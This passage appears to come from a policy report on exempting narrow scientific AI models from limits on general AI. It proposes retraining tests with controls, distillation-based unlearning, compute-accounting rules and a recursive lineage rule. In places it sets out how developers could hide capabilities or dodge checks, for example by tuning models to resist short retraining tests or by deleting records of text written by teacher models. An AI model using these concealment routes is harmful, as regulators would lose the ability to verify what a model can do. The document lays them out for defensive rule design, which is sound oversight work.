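Suppressed knowledge could also return without further training on relevant data. Circuit breaking, one suppression method, scrambles a model's internal states when it processes dangerous text. When O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with this protection on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the protection quickly stopped working. The filtered models learned nothing more about biological threats from the same articles.

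In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee, Foote and colleagues show that a model can behave as though it lacks a capability and still relearn it quickly. They trained one small model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost indistinguishable. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the same outputs, was about as slow as the English-only one.

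These experiments removed a topic or a language from a model that kept its other skills. A science model trained from random weights on sequences alone would lack nearly all general skills, which normally take trillions of tokens to acquire. A model with hidden general ability should therefore have a large head start when it is retrained.

### A retraining test with a control

A checker can look for that head start as follows:

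1. Choose general tasks outside the declared science, such as reading comprehension, school mathematics, programming and questions about history. Fix the tasks and the pass mark before seeing any results.
2. Test the model as delivered, using several prompt formats, with and without example answers. If it has adapters, test it without them too.
3. Retrain a copy on general text with a fixed budget, testing it at regular intervals. Repeat this at several learning rates and keep the best result.
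4. Do all of this with a control, a model of the same design and size that someone has trained from random weights on the same scientific data.
5. Compare how many tokens each model needs to reach the same score.

Retraining on about 300 million tokens would match the longest retraining by O'Brien and colleagues. Their runs took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. Lee and colleagues tried several learning rates and kept the strongest recovery, because a badly chosen rate can make a model look as if it has nothing to recover.

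The questions need to be chosen carefully, because a model can answer some of them without the knowledge they are meant to test. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, compared with 25% for guessing. They removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together, and measured the probability it gave each answer.

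The checker needs the control because retraining teaches general skills as well as recovering them. Even a model that started with no general skills will have learned some after 300 million tokens of English. The scientific data may also have taught general skills, especially if they include papers written in English. Without a control, the checker can't tell how much of the final score came from a general ancestor.

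If the declared model reaches 40% on a reading test after 10 million tokens of retraining and the control needs 150 million, the fifteenfold difference would be hard to explain by the scientific data. The checker should ideally train several controls from different random seeds to measure how much honestly declared models vary.

| As delivered | After retraining | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
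| Both models score well | No need to retrain | The scientific data taught the skill |
| Only the declared model scores well | No need to retrain | The skill came from another source |
| Both score poorly | The declared model recovers much faster | The weights still hold a hidden ability |
| Both score poorly | Both learn at the same rate | The test found no trace of a general ancestor |

The control takes by far the most compute of any part of the test. For the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens, it would take another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, almost five times the approval threshold in the MIRI draft. A control trained on a tenth of the data would take a tenth of the compute, but the shorter run might make the model learn English faster or slower. An authority could instead build a few controls for common designs and datasets and use them for many applications.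 If a developer has a good training record that begins with random weights, the checker could run this test only if other evidence raises doubts.

As another control, Lu and colleagues randomly shuffled the numbers within each of Qwen's weight matrices, which preserves the range of values but destroys the patterns learned from text. When they froze these weights and trained only adapters, the model learned to fold proteins less well than with the original weights. A checker who knows the suspected ancestor could train a shuffled copy of it on the declared scientific data. If that copy relearned English as slowly as the random control, the head start probably came from learned patterns rather than the sizes of the starting weights.

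### What the test can miss

A test with a fixed retraining budget can only reveal abilities that return within that budget, and a developer could deliberately slow their recovery. Lee and colleagues tested two methods designed to resist retraining and found that the protection weakened considerably under longer retraining, up to 500 steps. A model with such a safeguard might therefore pass a short test but regain its abilities in a longer one. For this reason, the authority should keep the exact budget and texts confidential until the developer has submitted the model.

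Testing only what a model remembers would miss its ability to use new information. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered questions about biological threats well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A science model that had forgotten most facts but could still read and reason might likewise answer questions using a manual or search results. Some of the general tasks should therefore provide all the necessary information in the prompt.

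Some scientific models have no text input or output, so the test can't be run on them. But if their inner layers come from a general model, someone could reconnect those layers to text.

To test for this, the checker can give both the declared model and the control new input and output layers for English and train them on the same text. This would need a larger training budget because the new layers start untrained. In Zhang and Goldstein's similar case, the ancestry test clearly recognized the parent only after 3.3 billion tokens. In time-series experiments by Roger and colleagues, fixed inner layers trained on language helped with numerical data, which suggests that the approach could work. But those experiments went from text to numbers, not back to text. Scientific training that changes every inner weight may also leave much less general capability to recover, and a negative result would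 be weak evidence until someone had tried the method on models of known ancestry.

### Removing ability by distillation

A developer who wants to keep using a model with a general ancestor could try to remove the general ability. Suppressing it is unreliable on its own, but Lee and colleagues found that distillation can make the suppression last. They suppressed an ability in one model, then trained a new model from random weights to match its outputs. The new model learned the remaining abilities but not the suppressed one. In some tests, it relearned that ability almost as slowly as a model that had never seen the relevant data.

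Training a new model is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The student's starting weights are

w_start = (1 − α) × w_suppressed + α × β × noise

where α sets how much of the old model to discard and β the strength of the random noise. A higher α gave more lasting removal but required more training. At the strongest setting, the result was as hard to retrain as a model trained from random weights on perfectly filtered data, at 60 to 80% of the compute. The developer needed to label only 0.01% of the original training data.

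They measured compute in training steps. If that excludes the compute used to run the teacher, the real saving is smaller. A teacher of the same size would add about a third to the student's compute and raise the range to 80 to 107%. For a science developer, full cleaning might therefore take as much compute as starting again from random weights. Full cleaning would make sense mainly if the teacher's predictions helped the student learn more from scarce scientific data.

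The method also did less well on a realistic model, Gemma-2-2B. It made dangerous knowledge harder to recover than suppression alone did, but lowered the MMLU score by 4.88% on average. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled on too little data, only 0.015% as much as the original training set.

Distillation can remove an ability or pass it on, depending on how much of that ability remains in the teacher's outputs. Hinton's student learned about 3s from the teacher's probabilities, whereas Lee and colleagues suppressed the unwanted skill in the teacher first, so its outputs carried little of it. Distillation removed the skill less effectively when the suppression had worked badly. One suppression method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on the addition and subtraction it was supposed to keep, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method. The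 student trained from that weaker teacher was less resistant to retraining.

A checker who receives a cleaned model should therefore ask for the suppressed teacher and test it before relying on the distillation. They should also ask for the student's starting weights, because a student with α below 1 still contains part of the general model's weights. They should run the retraining test on any cleaned model, since neither the method's name nor a low score on the delivered model shows how much ability remains.

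## Decide how far back the rule must look

A checker who has traced a model's ancestors still needs a rule that determines which of them disqualify it. Existing laws and proposals suggest six possible rules. Three models from earlier sections help to compare them:

- The *general-start model* is an 8-billion-parameter general model that a developer trained further on 1 trillion tokens of protein and DNA sequence.
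- The *taught model* has the same size and started from random weights, but a general model with 400 billion active parameters wrote the trillion tokens of protein text it learned from.
- The *merged model* is GatorTronLlama, which started from Llama-3.1-8B and learned from 282 billion tokens of clinical text before its developers merged it with Meta's chat model.

### Look only at the final run

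The simplest rule checks only the data from the last training run. One part of EU law comes close to this. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), if a second company modifies a model enough to take on this duty itself, its summary has to cover only the data it used for the modification. A company that did this by training an existing chatbot on protein sequences could therefore publish a summary that listed only protein sequences. This is the Commission's interpretation, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with binding force.

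In the EU, the original developer must normally publish its own summary of training data, so a reader can combine it with the later developer's summary. If a data-domain exemption depended only on the final training run, nobody would have to describe the data used in earlier training.

The second company takes on these duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. For the general-start model, this threshold would be 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, or 5 trillion tokens. The actual run used a fifth of that. If the company doesn't know how much compute trained the original model and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies. For most general models, the fixed threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP. The same run would exceed it, so a company could acquire duties because it knew less about the model it started from.

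The one-third test is also a poor guide for an exemption. The European Commission uses it to find modifications large enough to change a model significantly. With an exemption, the concern is how much of the original model remains, and a smaller modification usually leaves more of it.

The guidelines also treat further training differently depending on who does it. If the original developer continues training its own model, the result counts as the same model at a later stage, but an outside university doing the same work counts as modifying someone else's model. On this reading, TxGemma, which Google made from its own Gemma-2, would still be Gemma-2. A science exemption should treat identical files the same way, whoever trained them.

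All three example models pass a rule that covers only the final training run, because their developers can describe that run's data as biology or medicine.

### Count the compute behind inherited weights

The European Commission looks further back for another purpose. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Since a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by dividing the work into several runs, the guidelines include the following in the cumulative total:

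- all compute that directly updated the model's weights
- the compute that trained any weights the developer started from or merged in
- the compute that generated synthetic training data, unless the data are public

The developer also has to count the compute used to generate synthetic data it discards. If a teacher model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts.

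This method puts the general-start model at 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 16 times the compute of its scientific run. The merged model comes to at least 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP with the shared base counted once, plus whatever Meta used to turn that base into a chat model. The guidelines don't specify whether a base that contributed to both halves of a merge counts once or twice.

The guidelines don't count the compute used to train a teacher, which here is 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The taught model's total is therefore 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly all of it used to generate the text. If the developer published the text, the total would drop to 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, because the guidelines also exclude the compute used to generate public synthetic data. The European Commission excludes it because people may be unable to distinguish such data from other public data. That is a fair reason for text a developer finds on the internet,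 but the exclusion has no exception for text that the developer generated and published itself. The guidelines give no reason for leaving out the teacher's training.

Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos propose two simpler adjustments in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025). One is to count fine-tuning only if it uses more than 15% of the original training compute. The other is to assume that reusing an existing model can save up to nine tenths of the compute for a new one. The general-start model's scientific run used 6.7% of the original compute, so the 15% test would exclude it. The second adjustment would count the same run as up to 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. A tenfold saving is plausible, since Roger and colleagues found that a random start needed 6.8 times as many training steps as a general one, although they used a much smaller model. With the second adjustment, the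 regulator also doesn't need to find out how much compute an ancestor used, which many developers never publish.

### Count the teacher's training as well

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, argue that developers should count everything they spend on a project, including on training teacher models and versions they later discard. Their main reason is that developers will otherwise move work into whatever category the rule leaves out. In their example, DeepSeek put the direct development cost of DeepSeek-V3 at less than $6 million, but this did not include training R1, a stronger model from which V3 had learned by distillation.

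The example also shows why a lineage has to link checkpoints instead of product names. DeepSeek built R1 from the V3 base checkpoint and then used R1 to train the finished V3, so a lineage of product names would show each model as an ancestor of the other. Listing the V3 base checkpoint and the finished V3 separately avoids this.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, takes the opposing view. According to Casper and colleagues, its 2024 guidelines would count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches. That is easier to calculate, but it would exclude the training of a distilled model's teacher.

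Casper and colleagues also recommend separate thresholds for compute and cost, which would help when a developer buys a teacher's output. The buyer may not know how much compute the seller used, but it knows how much it paid. A trillion tokens would cost $10 million at the price assumed earlier, and training the taught model on them would cost about $40,000 at $3 per chip-hour. The token purchase would therefore put the project over a $1 million cost threshold, even if nobody could estimate the teacher's compute.

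New York's RAISE Act is a law on the safety of the most powerful models. The version the legislature passed in 2025 also covered a model distilled from a covered model if the compute for making it cost more than $5 million. Amendments removed that clause in March 2026. Even the original version would probably not have covered the taught model, because its own training cost less than $50,000.

### Why a compute total cannot decide an exemption

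Compute totals give a rough estimate of how capable a model might be, whatever it learned. An exemption for narrow scientific models, however, depends on where a model's abilities could have come from. The following totals, in FLOP, differ widely for the same three models, but none shows whether a model was derived from a general-purpose one.

| Model | Final run only | EU cumulative count | Casper and colleagues, ancestor trained by the same developer | Casper and colleagues, ancestor downloaded free |
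|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-start | 4.8 × 10^22 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 7.7 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^22 |
| Taught | 4.8 × 10^22 | 8.5 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^25 | 8.5 × 10^23 |
| Merged | 1.4 × 10^22 | At least 7.3 × 10^23 | At least 7.3 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^22 |

The last column is lower because Casper and colleagues leave out open models and data that a developer obtains free from others. They do this because it is often impossible to find out how much compute went into an open model, and because anyone can already use it, so every developer starts with at least its abilities. They would still count a model that the same developer released in the six months or so before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model, download it again and count only the compute used after that.

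These are good reasons when a regulator wants to know how much a developer has added to what is publicly available. In a science exemption, however, the exclusion would leave out the ancestor that the rule is meant to catch. The general-start model began as a free download, so its total would be the same as if the rule counted only the final run. Casper and colleagues were not writing about such an exemption. They also note that regulators may want a special rule for developers who start from an open model that already exceeds a threshold. SB 1047, a Californian bill vetoed in 2024, would have included such a rule.

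Adding the downloaded ancestor's compute to the total doesn't solve the problem. Evo 2, the DNA model with no reported general ancestor, took about 2 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A cumulative limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore ban Evo 2 and allow the model that started from general weights, which is the opposite of what a science exemption is for. Compute totals can determine which runs are large enough to need an exemption, but the exemption itself needs a condition on the model's ancestors.

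### Require every ancestor to qualify

The strictest rule goes back to random weights along every branch. A drafter can write it as a recursive definition, which applies the same conditions to a model and to each of its ancestors. A model qualifies if:

1. its developers used only data from the listed scientific fields to train it
2. its weights started from random numbers or from a model that qualifies
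3. every model that supplied text, probabilities or scores for its training qualifies
4. every model whose weights its developers merged into it qualifies

In symbols,

Q(m) = F(m) × Q(a_1) × Q(a_2) × … × Q(a_k)

Q(m) is 1 if model m qualifies and 0 if it doesn't. F(m) is 1 if m's own training data all came from the listed fields and 0 otherwise. The models a_1 to a_k are m's immediate ancestors. If F is 0 for m or any model in its lineage, the product is 0 and m doesn't qualify. The calculation always ends, because every ancestor existed before its descendant and the earliest ones started from random numbers.

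The diagram below shows a declared model D with four ancestors. Solid lines show inherited weights, and the dotted line shows text that one model wrote for another. A and G both started from random weights.

```
                       G (web text and code)
                       :
                       : writes captions
                       v
A ------------------>  B (sequences, captions) ---+
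(protein sequences)                               |
|                                                 +--> D (declared)
|                                                 |
+------------------->  C (protein structures) ----+
```

A qualifies because it has no ancestors and was trained only on protein sequences. C started from A and was trained only on protein structures, so it qualifies too. G was trained on web text and code, so it fails. B started from a qualifying model and its training data were all about proteins, but G generated the captions in that data, so B fails. D is the average of B and C, so it fails as well.

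A checker who looked only one step back from D would find two protein models, both trained on protein data and descended from a third protein model. The general model is two steps back and contributed no weights. If human curators had written the captions, all four protein models would qualify. The developer could also release C on its own.

The definition covers machine-made scientific data without a special exception. For example, the network whose predictions helped train AlphaFold 2 qualifies as a teacher because it had learned only from measured protein structures.

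The closest precedent for requiring developers to trace a model's weights back to their random initialization is the South Korean ministry's rejection of Naver's model over a borrowed encoder. That decision was about weights, so it doesn't show how a rule should treat teacher models used in distillation.

The definition is only as narrow as its list of fields. If the list included scientific papers, a model trained from random weights on a trillion tokens of English-language biology papers would satisfy all four conditions, but it would also learn to read and write English. The list therefore has to specify the form of the data, such as amino-acid sequences, atomic coordinates or temperature readings, as well as the subject. If it allows any prose, it should set a limit in tokens.

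### Allow listed ancestors

A more lenient rule would let developers start from certain general models or use them as teachers. The best case for this comes from Casper and colleagues' argument about free downloads. If anyone can already download a general model, a protein model made from it may add little to the general capability already available.

That holds only if the further training doesn't make the model more capable in general. An authority can't assume this, because Liu and colleagues raised a general model's scores on unrelated tests with a short run of protein training.

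The MIRI draft works somewhat like a list of every existing model, with a limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. If a science exemption raised that limit to 10^24, a developer could train an existing 8-billion-parameter model on about 21 trillion additional tokens, more than the 15 trillion used to train Llama 3. Each listed ancestor should therefore have its own limit on further training.

Each entry on the list should contain:

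- the hash of the exact file, because a base model and its chat version can differ greatly in general ability
- the permitted use, since a model that is acceptable as a starting point may be too capable to write a trillion tokens of training text
- the largest amount of further training allowed
- a date for review

The choice of models depends on how much general ability the authority will accept in a scientific model. Small, old models might still be useful to scientists. Riachi and colleagues got better forecasts by starting from T5 models of 60 to 770 million parameters. Listing every popular open model would make the exemption much easier to use, but most of the scientific models it covered could then be built on a modern chatbot.

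Free availability alone should not qualify a model for the list, because open models keep improving and the rule would admit more capable models over time. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators revisit compute thresholds every three to six months. The same interval would suit the list, but reviewers should measure each model's abilities instead of counting its downloads.

### Judge the finished model

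Another approach is to test what the model can do, regardless of its lineage. The summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar goes beyond an ordinary capability test by also covering systems that "can easily be modified" to show the banned abilities.

The summary may not match the bill introduced on September 23, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats humans at most cognitive tasks, or one able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gives a similar definition. Neither account includes the clause about easy modification, so a drafter who borrows the idea should take it from the summary and not assume the bill contains it.

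The bill's ban on "precursor" traits covers any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first of the six precursor traits, as Reason explains, is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. A protein model that kept the programming skill of a general-purpose model it was derived from might fall under the ban, depending on how strong the skill was and whether a hidden ability counts.

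The bill's criminal penalties also cover reckless violations, according to Reason. That could affect a developer who suspected that a downloaded checkpoint was derived from a general model and used it without checking. The separate pause on advanced AI begins at 10^25 operations, Stan reports, so none of the three example models would reach that threshold through its own training.

The European Commission already judges finished models when it decides whether they are general-purpose. Under its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. But the guidelines make an exception for models that can do only a narrow set of tasks. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP to simulate weather or physical systems would not be general-purpose if it produced none of those outputs and could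 do nothing else well.

A protein model built from a general model but given a new vocabulary of amino acids would probably get the same result, since it can't produce English. That result is sensible for a law about products on the market, but for a halt on dangerous training, it doesn't account for the fact that someone could reconnect the model's inner layers to text.

"Easily" needs a numerical definition. The MIRI draft leaves training below 10^22 FLOP free of oversight, which is enough to retrain an 8-billion-parameter model on about 208 billion tokens. A drafter could use the same threshold and call a modification easy if it takes less compute than that. A checker can't practically use that much compute on every model, but the retraining test described earlier takes only about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP for 300 million tokens.

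### The three models under the six rules

For the two rules that count compute, the table assumes a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the level at which the MIRI draft bans new models.

| Rule | General-start model | Taught model | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | Passes | Passes if the rule considers only the subject of the text | Passes |
| Count inherited weights | Passes | Passes | Passes, unless the chat training was very large |
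| Count teachers too | Passes | Fails if the developer trained the teacher, passes if it downloaded one | Passes, with the same condition |
| Every ancestor qualifies | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Listed ancestors allowed | Passes if the list includes the general model | Passes if the list allows this teacher to write text | Passes if the list includes both Llama models |
| Finished model | Depends on the retraining test | Probably fails, because it learned from a trillion tokens of English | Probably fails, because it follows general instructions well |

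Only the full-lineage rule rejects all three without depending on a compute limit, a list or a test result. It is the best default for large runs because it serves the same purpose as the exemption. The authority can still allow a few listed ancestors if it does so openly and limits the further training. Testing the finished model works better as an additional check before release than as a replacement for the lineage rule, because a developer needs permission before there is a finished model to test.

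The developer should have to prove the model's lineage. A drafter could adapt the similar arrangement that the European Commission uses for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. The EU AI Act presumes that such a model has high-impact capabilities, but the developer may present evidence that it doesn't. The developer's duties continue while the Commission considers the evidence, and the Commission can reverse a favorable decision if the information was wrong. The Commission also won't accept the argument that safeguards make a highly capable model safe enough to avoid the classification.

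If a developer sought a science exemption for a model with an undocumented ancestor, the authority would presume that the ancestor was a general model. The ordinary limits would apply until the developer rebutted this presumption with a training record. A developer who had suppressed the model's general ability would still need to document its lineage, because retraining often restores suppressed abilities.

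Casper and colleagues propose that developers submit an itemized report justifying each estimate and exclusion, which auditors could check. The same format would suit a model's lineage, with one line for each ancestor, what it contributed, and the file or record that proves it.

### Objections to going back to random weights

#### The rule would exclude useful scientific models

Five of the seven scientific models compared in the section on starting weights began as general models. A full-lineage rule would disqualify all five. If they were retrained from random weights, some would be less accurate or need much more training.

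At current sizes, though, some models would not need the exemption. The scientific training of LOGOS and TxGemma used far less compute than the level at which the MIRI draft bans further training. The draft would ban Intern-S1's run, which took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, but Intern-S1 would fail a science-only test anyway. The objection will matter more if scientific models grow or if a law sets lower limits.

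An authority could reduce the cost by helping to create qualifying ancestors. A public laboratory could train a protein or DNA model from random weights, keep a full training record, and let everyone start from that model. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA, about as many as Evo 2 processed, would take 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Under the assumptions used earlier for re-running a training segment, the chip time would cost about $375,000, or twice as much with 16-bit arithmetic. Projects that depend on English, such as one that reads doctors' notes, would still need a listed ancestor or ordinary approval.

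#### Scientific data already contain machine-written text

Public databases include annotations from language models, and recent papers include sentences from chatbots. Read strictly, the recursive definition would disqualify a protein model trained on a single such sentence, and few developers could prove that their training data contained none.

The rule therefore needs a tolerance and should distinguish labels from free text. Suppose a general model assigns each protein to one of 1,000 categories. Each label carries at most about 10 bits of information, because 2^10 is 1,024. A 500-token explanation written with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens can carry up to about 8,500 bits, at 17 bits per token. Real text carries much less than that, but it also contains grammar, facts and reasoning that a category label doesn't. The rule could allow labels from a fixed list, whether a person or a model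 assigned them, and limit machine-written prose.

The limit should be a number of tokens rather than a percentage, because even 1% of a trillion-token run is more than Choi and colleagues used to train their version of GPT-2. An allowance of 100 million tokens, or 0.01% of that run, would still cover many stray passages. Text that the developer had a general model generate should count in full, even if it has since been published. This would avoid the gap in the EU's treatment of public synthetic data.

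#### General models write the code and clean the data

AI systems do much of the work of building other AI systems. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, cites a report by Anthropic that AI completed 26% of the company's internal research and development work with only high-level supervision as of August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier. A figure from one leading AI company is weak evidence about a protein laboratory, but scientists use the same coding tools. If the rule counted every model that wrote a line of training code as an ancestor, soon almost no model would qualify as trained only on scientific data.

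The recursive definition avoids this by covering only models that supplied weights, text, probabilities or scores for training. Training code determines how the weights are adjusted, but the network doesn't learn from the code's text. An inspector can also read the code and re-run it. If the program loads a checkpoint or sends questions to a chatbot during training, the other conditions apply to that checkpoint or chatbot.

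The same distinction applies to simulations. If a chatbot writes a program that solves the equations of airflow, the equations still determine the program's output, and a model trained on that output learns about airflow. If the program instead assembles English sentences about airflow, its output should count as machine-written text.

Data cleaning is harder to classify. A general model that removes duplicate gene sequences passes on almost none of its capability. One that chooses the best billion passages from a large collection has more influence, and one that rewrites each passage acts as a teacher model. The rule could exempt selection as long as the selected items remain unchanged and the developer keeps the selection code and the rejected data. It should treat any rewritten passage as machine-written text.

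#### Nobody can reliably detect a teacher

A dishonest developer could use a general model to write its annotations, then delete the records and attribute the text to human curators. Tests of the finished weights would not reveal this, and tests of the outputs are unreliable. An unenforceable rule might burden honest developers and give dishonest ones an advantage.

This is the strongest objection to including teachers, and better tests may not arrive soon. But the rule can be enforced without testing the model. Using a teacher to write a trillion tokens leaves invoices or a large gap in a company's computing records, and employees know about it. Penalties for a false declaration would give those employees a reason to refuse and managers a reason to check where their data came from.

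The drafter can also limit how much a hidden teacher model can pass on by strictly restricting the form of the data. If the declared model's vocabulary contains only the 20 amino acids and a few control symbols, and its training data contain only sequences, a teacher can't pass it any English sentences. The teacher could still shape the model's knowledge of proteins, but the exemption is meant to allow that. The restriction therefore prevents much of the transfer that detection would miss. It offers less protection for models that need prose, so for those the authority should require disclosure of the text's source and a retraining test.

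Dropping teacher models from the rule altogether would be a mistake, because it would give developers a lawful way around the conditions on starting weights and merges. A company could have its general model write any amount of scientific prose, train a new model on that prose from random weights, and truthfully declare the new model as trained only on scientific data.

#### Capability tests would be more direct

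If the purpose is to keep general capability out of scientific models, it might seem simpler to test for that capability and ignore the model's lineage. A test would allow a harmless protein model whose distant ancestor was a chatbot, and it would exclude a model that had become general in a way the lineage rule didn't cover.

Both are real advantages, but the authority has to decide about a large run before it starts, when there is nothing to test. By the time a test shows that the finished model is too capable, the developer already has the weights and others may have copied them. A low score is also hard to interpret because the model may have hidden abilities, and the retraining test needs a control that may take as much compute to train as the declared model.

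An inspector can check at least the starting weights before the run begins. After the run, the authority can test the model before allowing its release. If a model with a clean record scores high on general tasks, the record is false, the model learned more from the data than expected, or the list of fields is too broad. In the last two cases the developer has done nothing wrong, but the authority should still be able to withhold the exemption from that model and correct the list before the next application.
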